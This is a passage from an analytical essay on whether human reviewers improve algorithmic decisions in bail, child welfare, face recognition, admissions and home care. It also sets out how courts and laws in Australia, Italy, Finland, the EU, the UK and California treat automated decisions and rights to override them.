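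Green's main objection is that most of the evidence suggests people can't catch the errors. Automation bias leads them to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. He connects this with what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

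Green also objects that the promise of review makes flawed systems acceptable to the public while shifting blame for the results to the reviewers. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Green thinks an agency that would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. This would hold to some extent even if reviewers were excellent, because accurate review can't justify a tool that violates people's rights, even if the tool works well. For most systems, though, the strength of his argument depends on how poorly reviewers perform.

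### Experiments with risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 members of the American public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the prediction of a statistical model about as accurate as those American courts use. Green and Chen knew what had happened to every defendant and paid participants a bonus for accuracy.

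Each estimate's score is one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so a perfect estimate scores 1 and a guess of 50% always scores 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of defendants who kept to the terms of release but whom the participant or model rated as likely to break them.

| | Average score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's prediction | 0.756 | 17.7% |
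| People shown the prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the prediction outscored the model. More confident participants were less accurate, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

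Participants also raised the model's estimate more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for White defendants (22.0%). When Green and Chen accounted for criminal record, age and the other facts in the profile, the defendant's race was no longer significantly associated with participants' departures from the model. Participants seem to have reacted to previous convictions that the model had already counted, and Black defendants had more of them on average.

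This is good evidence that a person with no extra knowledge can't improve on a model by adjusting its output. The participants saw the five facts the model used, plus race and sex. They had no relevant knowledge that was missing from the record, so they had little chance of a C above zero in the lens model. An assessor who has visited the applicant at home may have such knowledge.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If the same holds for decisions that are simply right or wrong, reviewers intervene on wrong decisions less often than on right ones (s is lower than f), and review can reduce errors only where the system is wrong more than half the time.

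A score may also change what a reviewer thinks the decision is about. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) examined whether risk scores make people more attentive to risk at the expense of other aims. Green's survey cites this and other experiments in which judges, law students and lay people given a score put more weight on risk in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. This matters when reviewers are expected to supply the considerations that the model leaves out.

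### Judges and their overrides

Judges have information about a defendant that a risk score leaves out, and they have full authority to ignore the score. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult one. It recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones.

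These studies show that judges used their discretion and that doing so widened racial disparities. Because of the selective labels problem, the studies don't show how many overrides were mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed their method to measure this.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes what they call the first real-world field experiment of this kind. A judge received risk scores and a recommendation for randomly selected cases and decided the others without them. They report that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how the defendants later behaved, which counts against strong automation bias in that courtroom but also means that the scores did little good.

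### Child-welfare screeners and admissions officers

The most favourable evidence that reviewers can tell good advice from bad comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm shows them a score for the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result but cites a larger number of studies with contrary findings.

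Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities in the same office. According to Lee and colleagues, the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, and the workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, human discretion widened a disparity. The narrower gap doesn't establish which children the county should have investigated, because workers could have narrowed it by correcting errors or by making new ones.

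These studies date from before 2025. Newer field evidence comes from a selective American university, where Lee and colleagues worked with the admissions office on 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see, so they could test whether applicants benefited from getting the higher score by chance.

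Showing admissions officers the higher score helped applicants only slightly, if at all. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, it raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, used the score mainly to decide where to focus, and never rejected anyone on the score alone.

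The experiment tested whether officers are swayed by arbitrary differences between models. It could not test whether they catch errors, because nobody can say which applicants a university should have admitted. The estimate's margin of uncertainty includes a benefit of about one percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so luck could still have mattered to some of them. Even so, the effect would have been much larger if officers had followed the score closely. Experienced staff with plenty of other information evidently don't necessarily behave like Green and Chen's participants.

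### Reviewing face matches

A second recent experiment measured both rates in the break-even condition. Face recognition software reports a match when the similarity between two photographs exceeds a threshold. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers a mix of true matches and pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. Each volunteer judged nine false matches and three true ones.

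At the loosest setting they studied, the volunteers accepted only 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest, they accepted 21% and caught the other 79%. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that even untrained reviewers can significantly reduce false matches. But the volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. With s at 79% and f at 33% in the condition, this review would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 29% of the reported matches were false.

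An f of 33% is a rough estimate, and probably too high for ordinary true matches. The researchers chose the most difficult pairs, and with three false pairs for every true one, volunteers may have got into the habit of answering "different". The two mistakes also differ in seriousness, since a false match may lead the police to arrest an innocent person, while a missed true match deprives them of a lead.

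The catch rate falls at stricter settings because a stricter threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves the pairs of strangers who look most alike. A better system therefore makes review harder to justify, because fewer decisions are wrong, which raises the standard reviewers must meet, and the remaining errors are harder to spot. Edakoth and colleagues also found that the share of false matches volunteers accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. An agency could therefore choose between two equally accurate products by testing which one's errors its staff catch more often.

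The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, whereas police officers usually do. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London, in which officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, where the police chief said the software was wrong 96% of the time, officers arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect match. At that error rate, reviewers as good as the volunteers would have helped a great deal. Automation bias may explain why the officers did worse, though the volunteers also had high-quality, passport-style photographs.

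### What separates good review from poor review

The results are mixed mainly because some reviewers had more information that the model lacked than others did. Green and Chen's participants had almost none, while the admissions officers had whole documents that their model didn't use. Lee and colleagues mention a similar result from Georgia State University, where an algorithm identifies students who may need help. Researchers there estimated that in about two-thirds of their interventions, advisers had plausibly used knowledge of the student that didn't come from the algorithm. For the home-care agency, this suggests that a reviewer who telephones the applicant may catch the assessor's mistakes, whereas one who only rereads the form will probably repeat them.

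More information does not always improve a reviewer's judgement, however. Judges see defendants in person, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that what judges noticed in the courtroom made their predictions worse on balance. Whether a reviewer's extra knowledge helps has to be measured for each kind of decision.

Using that knowledge takes time. Reviewing 10,000 cases at two minutes each takes 333 hours. If the reviewer phones each applicant and spends half an hour on the case, it takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year. An organisation that automated to save money will be tempted to choose the shorter review, which is less likely to turn up anything new. None of these experiments varied the time reviewers had, so they don't show how much extra time would help.

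Reviewers also need the authority to change the outcome without risk to themselves. Requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override makes both good and bad overrides less likely. The Allegheny workers still rejected bad scores under such a requirement, so it does not always make review a formality. Kentucky's judges had far more authority and used it in ways that increased disparities.

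Incentives influence which errors a reviewer looks for. On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, began using an AI programme called WISeR in six states. It screens certain services that doctors have ordered, before either treatment or payment. The Contrarian reports that the contractors who run it are paid from the savings their denials produce. The article gives no figures for wrongful denials, but it is reasonable to infer harm from this arrangement, because a contractor loses money each time one of its reviewers reverses a denial. A private insurer that reviews its own refusals has a similar incentive, at least in the short run, since it keeps what it does not pay out.

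A single catch rate would not reveal the problem. Suppose an automated coverage system wrongly denies 250 treatments and wrongly approves another 250, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrongful approvals but only 10% of the wrongful denials. Their overall catch rate is 35%, close to the rate in the first example, but 225 of the 250 patients wrongly denied treatment still go without it. Anyone assessing this kind of review should therefore ask for s and f separately for denials and approvals. Paying reviewers a flat fee would remove the bias towards denial, but it would not make them good at the task. Green and Chen paid their participants for accuracy, and the participants still did worse than the model.

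### Remedies for case review

One promising change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), with 1,156 people who predicted defendants' behaviour and 732 who predicted whether borrowers would default. They compared six arrangements. In one, participants saw no prediction from the model. In four others, they saw its prediction as a plain number, as an answer already filled in, with an explanation, or with feedback on the actual outcome after each case. In the sixth, they made their own estimate, then saw the model's and could revise.

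Estimating first produced the most accurate predictions in both tasks, while feedback did not reliably improve on having no model at all. But under every arrangement, participants failed to rely on the model more when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate, so even those who estimated first were not good at detecting its errors. Estimating first also requires the reviewer to do the whole assessment, so the organisation loses much of the saving from automation.

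If the home-care agency's assessors write down the hours they think are appropriate before they see the model's answer, the agency also gets a record of independent judgements. A run of cases in which assessors wrote ten hours and the model gave none would point to a fault in the model, even if the assessors then accepted the model's answer.

In the research Green cites, explaining a model's output did not help people use its predictions better. In some experiments, explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In one, people trusted explanations that had no connection with how the algorithm worked.

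An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, much as the face-matching experiment did. It puts decisions it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue, counts how many the reviewers correct, and removes the planted cases before they affect anyone. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The organisation also needs to plant correct decisions to measure f, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, because small differences in f strongly affect the break-even condition. With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 40%, review does good if f is 1% but harm if f is 5%, and the organisation would need several hundred correct cases to tell these two values apart.

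Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. The home-care agency could attach the wrong person's diagnosis to a file, or add up the points incorrectly, and see who notices. It could not easily plant a case with the wrong number of hours, because it has no agreed right number. High marks would show the agency that reviewers were paying attention, but it would learn little about their judgement. The test will also overstate how careful reviewers are if they can recognise the planted cases.

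Organisations can check reviewers' work on real cases by sampling the decisions where reviewers agreed with the system. They tend to examine overrides instead, because these are unusual and somebody has to justify them. In the example of 10,000 cases, reviewers overrode 675 decisions, and about 70% of these overrides were mistakes. The override rate of 6.75% might still reassure a manager who feared rubber-stamping. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing, but a count of disagreements can't show whether they were justified.

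All 300 errors that the reviewers missed were among the 9,325 decisions they accepted. A second reviewer could re-examine 500 of those decisions, chosen at random, without knowing what the system or the first reviewer had decided. About 16 of the 500 would be errors. How many of them are caught depends on the second reviewer's judgement, and if the two reviewers share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong answer. This is still the only one of these checks that looks for the system's real errors among decisions everyone has accepted.

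### Institutional oversight

Green thinks such improvements deserve research but doubts that they can make human oversight adequate as the main safeguard. He proposes "institutional oversight" before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human review will work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He suggests a process like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve new surveillance technology after a public meeting.

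Green would make the human role depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could largely decide, and Green warns that too much human involvement might make the results worse. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them. He would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police.

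This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that offers review as its safeguard should be able to give rough values for s and f, and few can. The weak point is the kind of test Green recommends. He would have developers run laboratory experiments, first with lay people, because these are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The findings on the admissions officers and the Allegheny workers suggest that results depend greatly on what staff know and how their office works, so an agency would learn more from testing its own reviewers on real files. It would also have to repeat the measurement, as Green recognises, because judges' use of risk scores has changed over time.

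Green recommends changing or abandoning an algorithm that ignores something important, instead of relying on overrides. The home-care model gives the 81-year-old woman no care because it was built to predict hospital admissions. An attentive reviewer might grant her ten hours, but would have to notice the same fault again in every similar file.

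## What the law says about who decided and who may override

A reviewer who thinks the 81-year-old woman needs ten hours of care can grant them only if the law lets a reviewer replace the system's outcome. If an official made the original decision, another official can usually reconsider it, a court can ask what the first official took into account, and somebody owes the woman reasons. Reconsideration, court review and getting reasons all become harder if nobody made the decision.

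### A letter without a decision

For example, Mr Pintarich owed income tax to the Australian Taxation Office and had asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in the name of a deputy commissioner, which said he could settle the debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000 by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. It explained that an officer had typed some details into a template program and had not read the resulting letter.

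In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three appeal judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that an official normally makes a decision by reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that Mr Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest, so he had no decision to rely on. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, answered that technology had changed how agencies decide and the law's idea of a decision had to change with it. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could send someone a decision and later say it was not a decision.

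The majority's test suits the facts of the case, because the officer never meant to waive anything. It would work badly for an agency whose software decides thousands of cases with no official thinking about any of them. The agency could disown a grant it regretted, and a person it had refused might have no decision to challenge. The test also requires the human thought to occur when the outcome appears, whereas on the encoding view it occurred earlier, when people wrote the rule.

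### Statutes that name the decision-maker

Parliament can avoid doubt about who made an automated decision by declaring whose decision it is. *Computer says “no”* (Hogan-Doran, 2017) quotes section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control". The law then treats the program's decision as the minister's own, even if the minister has never heard of the visa applicant.

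A provision of this kind identifies whom the applicant can sue but leaves open whose judgement the decision contains, as Justice Melissa Perry pointed out in a passage that Hogan-Doran reproduces. Perry asked whether an agency that "delegates" a decision to software has given its authority to the programmer, the policy-maker, the authorised official or the computer. She questioned whether delegation is the right word, since a program never acts independently of the people behind it, and asked what happens when software decides some elements of a decision and a person decides the rest. In her view, an official's power to delegate to another person doesn't extend to a computer unless a statute expressly allows it.

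Some of the grounds on which a court can set a decision aside are also easier to apply to software than others. A court can ask whether a program applied the wrong legal test or ignored something relevant, much as it would with an official. But a decision made for an improper purpose is unlawful because of what was in the decision-maker's mind. Hogan-Doran counts the reduced risk of such motives as a benefit of automation, but automation may also make them harder to prove. If officials set a threshold to keep out a group they dislike, the program will apply it without any motive, and the applicant will have to find evidence of the officials' motive.

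Naming the minister as decision-maker doesn't ensure that anyone corrects mistakes. Section 495B of the Migration Act allows the minister to substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working properly, but not if it worked as designed and produced a bad result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, a report on a man's complaint about his family's protection visas and his own temporary visa, shows that correction also depends on staff being willing to question the program. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, told staff to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to be ready to check it when someone raises a serious question.

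A law passed in August 2026 has reopened this debate for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reports that the Senate passed the NDIS amendment bill by 28 votes to 12 on 18 August and that it became law two days later. She says the law gives a computer program the power to make decisions and removes a right of appeal. She opposes the law, and her article also mentions denials about automation.

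According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards tools that generate a person's budget after someone has assessed their needs. Software can add up a budget without exercising judgement, but before it can decide whether a particular support is "reasonable and necessary", the scheme's long-standing test, somebody must turn that standard into a rule. Hogan-Doran describes official Australian guidance from 2007 that was based on the assumption that agencies would leave matters of discretion and judgement to people.

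### Human decisions at the design stage

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has held that the human decision lies in the design of the software. Its judgment no. 2270 of April 2019 concerned schoolteachers whom the education ministry's software had posted around the country during a recruitment drive. The teachers complained that the software had ignored their preferences and sent them far from home, while colleagues ranked below them got the posts they wanted.

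The court recommended software for large numbers of standard cases, but it described the rule inside the software as a general administrative rule that people had made and the machine only applied. The ministry therefore had to make the rule intelligible and keep it reasonable and proportionate, and judges had to be able to review it in full. Officials had to exercise any discretion when they designed the software, because they could leave none to the software.

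In December 2019, in judgment no. 8472 and two companion rulings on similar postings, the same court added that the decision belongs to the public body that holds the legal power. That body must be able to check the logic and lawfulness of what the algorithm does. Drawing on European data protection law, the court also required some human contribution that can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The April ruling alone would have allowed an agency to think carefully once and then let the software run, but the December rulings also require someone who can intervene afterwards.

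These judgments come close to making the encoding view the law. They improve on *Pintarich* because an agency can't escape responsibility by showing that nobody thought about the case. They also deal better with rules that nobody knowingly adopted. If a programmer in Italy mistakenly made pregnant women ineligible, as happened in Colorado, the agency would still have to defend the result as its own, and would presumably lose.

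Finland wrote a similar idea into legislation that took effect in May 2023. Finnish officials are personally liable for what they do in office, and the parliamentary ombudsman had criticised the tax administration's automated decisions partly because it was unclear which official was answerable for them. Under the new provisions, an authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if a person has already judged the part that does. People must have written the rules in advance, based on the law. The authority must document and test the rules, identify the responsible officials in its documents, and formally decide to put the rules into use. Anyone dissatisfied with a decision can ask for a correction free of charge, and a person must handle the request.

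Under Finnish law, the home-care agency could run its points table if an assessor still judged how much help each applicant needs. It could not let either of its trained models decide alone, because a computer fitted their weights. The imitation model, for example, gives five extra hours to people who live alone, and no official could sign for that as a rule derived from the law. The Finnish approach makes it clear who decided by excluding cases from automation where this would be unclear. This requires more staff time. Naming an official also doesn't prevent mistakes, since the person who signed may have misunderstood the code, as senior officials in Arkansas did.

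### The right to a human decision

Laws on attribution settle who is responsible for an automated decision, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts when an organisation may make one. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

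A public agency that allocates home care can seldom rely on a contract or on freely given consent, so it would normally need a law that permits "solely" automated decisions. Otherwise, it must involve a person in its decisions. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

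Under these guidelines, an assessor who visited the woman, read the model's number and decided on the hours herself would count. One who read only the number and clicked "approve" wouldn't, even if she were free to click something else. But the test doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer catches, although the experiments on case review suggest that this most needs measuring. An agency can satisfy the guidelines with conscientious, well-trained reviewers who overturn more right decisions than wrong ones.

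It can also be unclear which step is the decision under Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay and sells it to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a low score.

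The Court of Justice reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, or SCHUFA, which would have had no duty to say. Under the ruling, a software vendor can be a decision-maker in law if its output in effect determines the outcome, even when another organisation formally makes the decision. If the home-care agency bought its hospital-admission scores from a company and refused everyone below 10%, the company and the agency would probably both be decision-makers.

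The court didn't define "strongly". The American admissions officers who saw a score but used it mainly to decide where to focus probably didn't rely on it strongly enough to meet the test, because a lower score hardly changed an applicant's chances. The university needed an experiment with thousands of applications to show this. Most organisations have no such evidence, and an outsider who wants to prove that a lender follows its scores has even less.

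In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this duty. The points table would be easy to explain in this way, unlike a sum of many decision trees.

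### The fine on Uber

The largest test so far of what "solely automated" means is a Dutch case against Uber, which has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case. A French human rights group submitted complaints from 171 Uber drivers to France's data protection authority, which passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

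The authority decided in 2026 that these were fully automated decisions in breach of Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It fined the company €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has ended the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

Uber had faced a similar claim in an earlier civil case, in which a group of drivers told the Dutch courts that software had dismissed them for fraud. Uber replied that its specialist staff had examined each case. The first court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023 because Uber had not shown what the staff had done or what qualified them to do it. The appeal court considered their role little more than symbolic. Uber had to supply the evidence about its review, so an organisation that relies on human review needs records of what its reviewers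 read, how long they took and what they changed.

Human judgement still contributed to the account closures for low ratings, because passengers rated the drivers and someone at Uber set the minimum average. But the passengers weren't deciding whether a driver should keep working, and whoever set the minimum wasn't considering any particular driver. Article 22 requires a person to consider the driver's own case, so the judgement already contained in the ratings and the threshold doesn't meet the requirement.

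### British, Californian and European rules compared

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with less restrictive articles, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it provides safeguards. The older restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. California's privacy agency has adopted rules that will apply from January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

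| | What counts as human involvement | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A reviewer with authority and competence who considers the relevant data (from guidelines) | A decision not made solely by machine, subject to exceptions |
| UK, since February 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define further | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
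| California, from January 2027 | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, the right to opt out |

Home-care records contain health data, so a British agency would often remain under the stricter rule. California's definition is the most exact of the three, but its rules apply to businesses and would not cover a state's benefits office. They also allow a business to refuse an opt-out request if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Green objects to relying on appeals because they leave the applicant to do the work of challenging the decision.

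All three rules give organisations an incentive to add a reviewer, because sufficient human review exempts a decision from the rules for automated decisions. If the home-care agency adds an assessor who meets the Californian definition, the technology no longer counts as replacing a human decision. The woman could lose her legal right to an explanation once the assessor officially becomes the decision-maker, even if the assessor knows nothing about how the model works.

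Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that a person can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide on benefits and essential services. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for the other.

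The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the first home-care system, a points table, would probably not count as AI or fall under Article 14, unlike the two trained models. In Europe, a person refused care by a badly drafted table would have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law, though she can suffer as much as someone refused by a model.

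### Australia's aged care assessment tool

The law does not allow an override in Australia's home-care system for older people. The Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the person and fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), separate algorithms then determine the person's funding classification and priority. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the Australian National Audit Office, describes the funding algorithm as rules-based.

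The annual amounts range from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to an April 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times, *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level mistake therefore costs the person or the government about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

According to the same analysis, the best way to develop the rules would have been to assess many people, record the services they received and see which services led to good results at each level of need. The analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts scored how much support a person with given answers would need. The tool is therefore more like the home-care agency's system, which imitated its assessors, than a model trained on outcomes. It has the same weakness, because agreement with the experts would not show that they were right.

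Even that agreement is uncertain, because the algorithm may give systematically less funding than experts would, according to the Hindustan Times analysis. If so, something lowered the amounts between the experts' scores and the final rules, and those who set the levels would have to account for it. The questionnaire also combines 11 validated instruments, each with its own error rate, and the errors can accumulate.

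### Who decides an older person's funding

On paper, assessment delegates, who hold the legal power to decide, set classification levels, but in practice they can't choose them. An internal email of 14 October 2025 headed "Dot points on override", included in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), says that delegates approve access to services and "also decide on the classification levels". SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that the assessor gathers the information, helps to prepare a support plan and approves some services, but may not replace the automated result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if it seems clinically wrong.

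A delegate in this position might still make a decision under *Pintarich*, because she can conclude that the software has produced level 3 and issue that result. But the European guidelines would not count her role as meaningful human involvement, because she can't change the outcome.

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the arrangement in parliament in February 2026. He said that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on assessors to document their advice first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He is right that assessors supply the facts. But Meehl distinguished the facts from the way they are combined, and the critics object to how the algorithm combines them. An assessor who thinks the questionnaire has missed something can only describe the person again in the boxes provided.

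The government's main argument is consistency. According to EconoTimes, the department says that aged care money is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. The argument is serious because letting assessors change the level would bring back some of the differences between their decisions, and people who knew how to argue would probably do better.

However, it depends on assessors filling in the questionnaire in the same way. The Ombudsman later found that the department had neither enforced the quality checks in its contracts with assessment companies nor verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a report in The Guardian.

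### Complaints and a bill to restore discretion

By April 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment. Requests for help to a national advocacy service had also risen by half over three months, according to the Hindustan Times analysis. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that the tool had become prescriptive. Liao later reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests had risen nearly sixfold.

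The number of requests can't show how often the tool is wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it continued at that rate, 800 requests in about five months would be roughly one per hundred assessments. But, as with other appeals, many errors never lead to a request, and the Hindustan Times analysis points out that older people often don't know the reasoning behind their score.

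When the Ombudsman announced an investigation in April, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill that, according to HelloCare (2026), would let assessors vary the result when their clinical judgement indicates it is inaccurate, require each notice to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed a bill of this kind and that the government is blocking it. It also claims that the department warned the minister three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override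 the result.

### The Ombudsman's findings

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace its decisions. According to Orange City Life, he also judged that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them. That is a more basic failing than a faulty formula, because an agency that is unsure who holds the power to decide can't tell its staff what to do when a result looks wrong.

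Anderson also criticised the department for leaving the public unable to see how answers lead to results. EconoTimes reports that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. These were to give people a route to review, with plain-language explanations and published rules, and to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department published information on the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. This is a good practical test of openness, because a family's adviser who could recalculate the level could tell whether the dispute concerns the facts or the rule.

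The department answered that it had tested the questions in 22,000 live assessments in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 completed assessments to revise the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trials of the questions can also show that assessors can use them without showing that the resulting funding is enough.

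EconoTimes and SocialMag both make clear that Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or count how many people had received a wrong one. In the report, he cites complaints, including one from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. These complaints justify investigation, but they don't establish an error rate. The evidence that the system is hard to challenge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is inaccurate.

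### What a power to override would do

Anderson wants parliament to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. According to UA.News, assessors can refer decisions they think are mistaken to the department under a procedure announced in July, but Anderson doubts that this is enough. The government has also announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

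The two proposals give the power to override to different people. A delegate who can override at once may act on what the assessor saw in the home before the person has gone without care. Officials at the department would see fewer cases and could treat similar ones alike, but they would mostly be working from the file. The research on clinicians and their models gives some support to letting the delegate override, because experienced people who gathered their own information were most likely to know something that the formula left out.

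That support depends on the assessors being experts, which the department has not checked. Nobody can yet apply the break-even condition either, because the share of wrong results is unknown. A power to override would help most if delegates had to record which level they would have chosen and which fact the questionnaire missed. The department could then see whether overrides followed a pattern.

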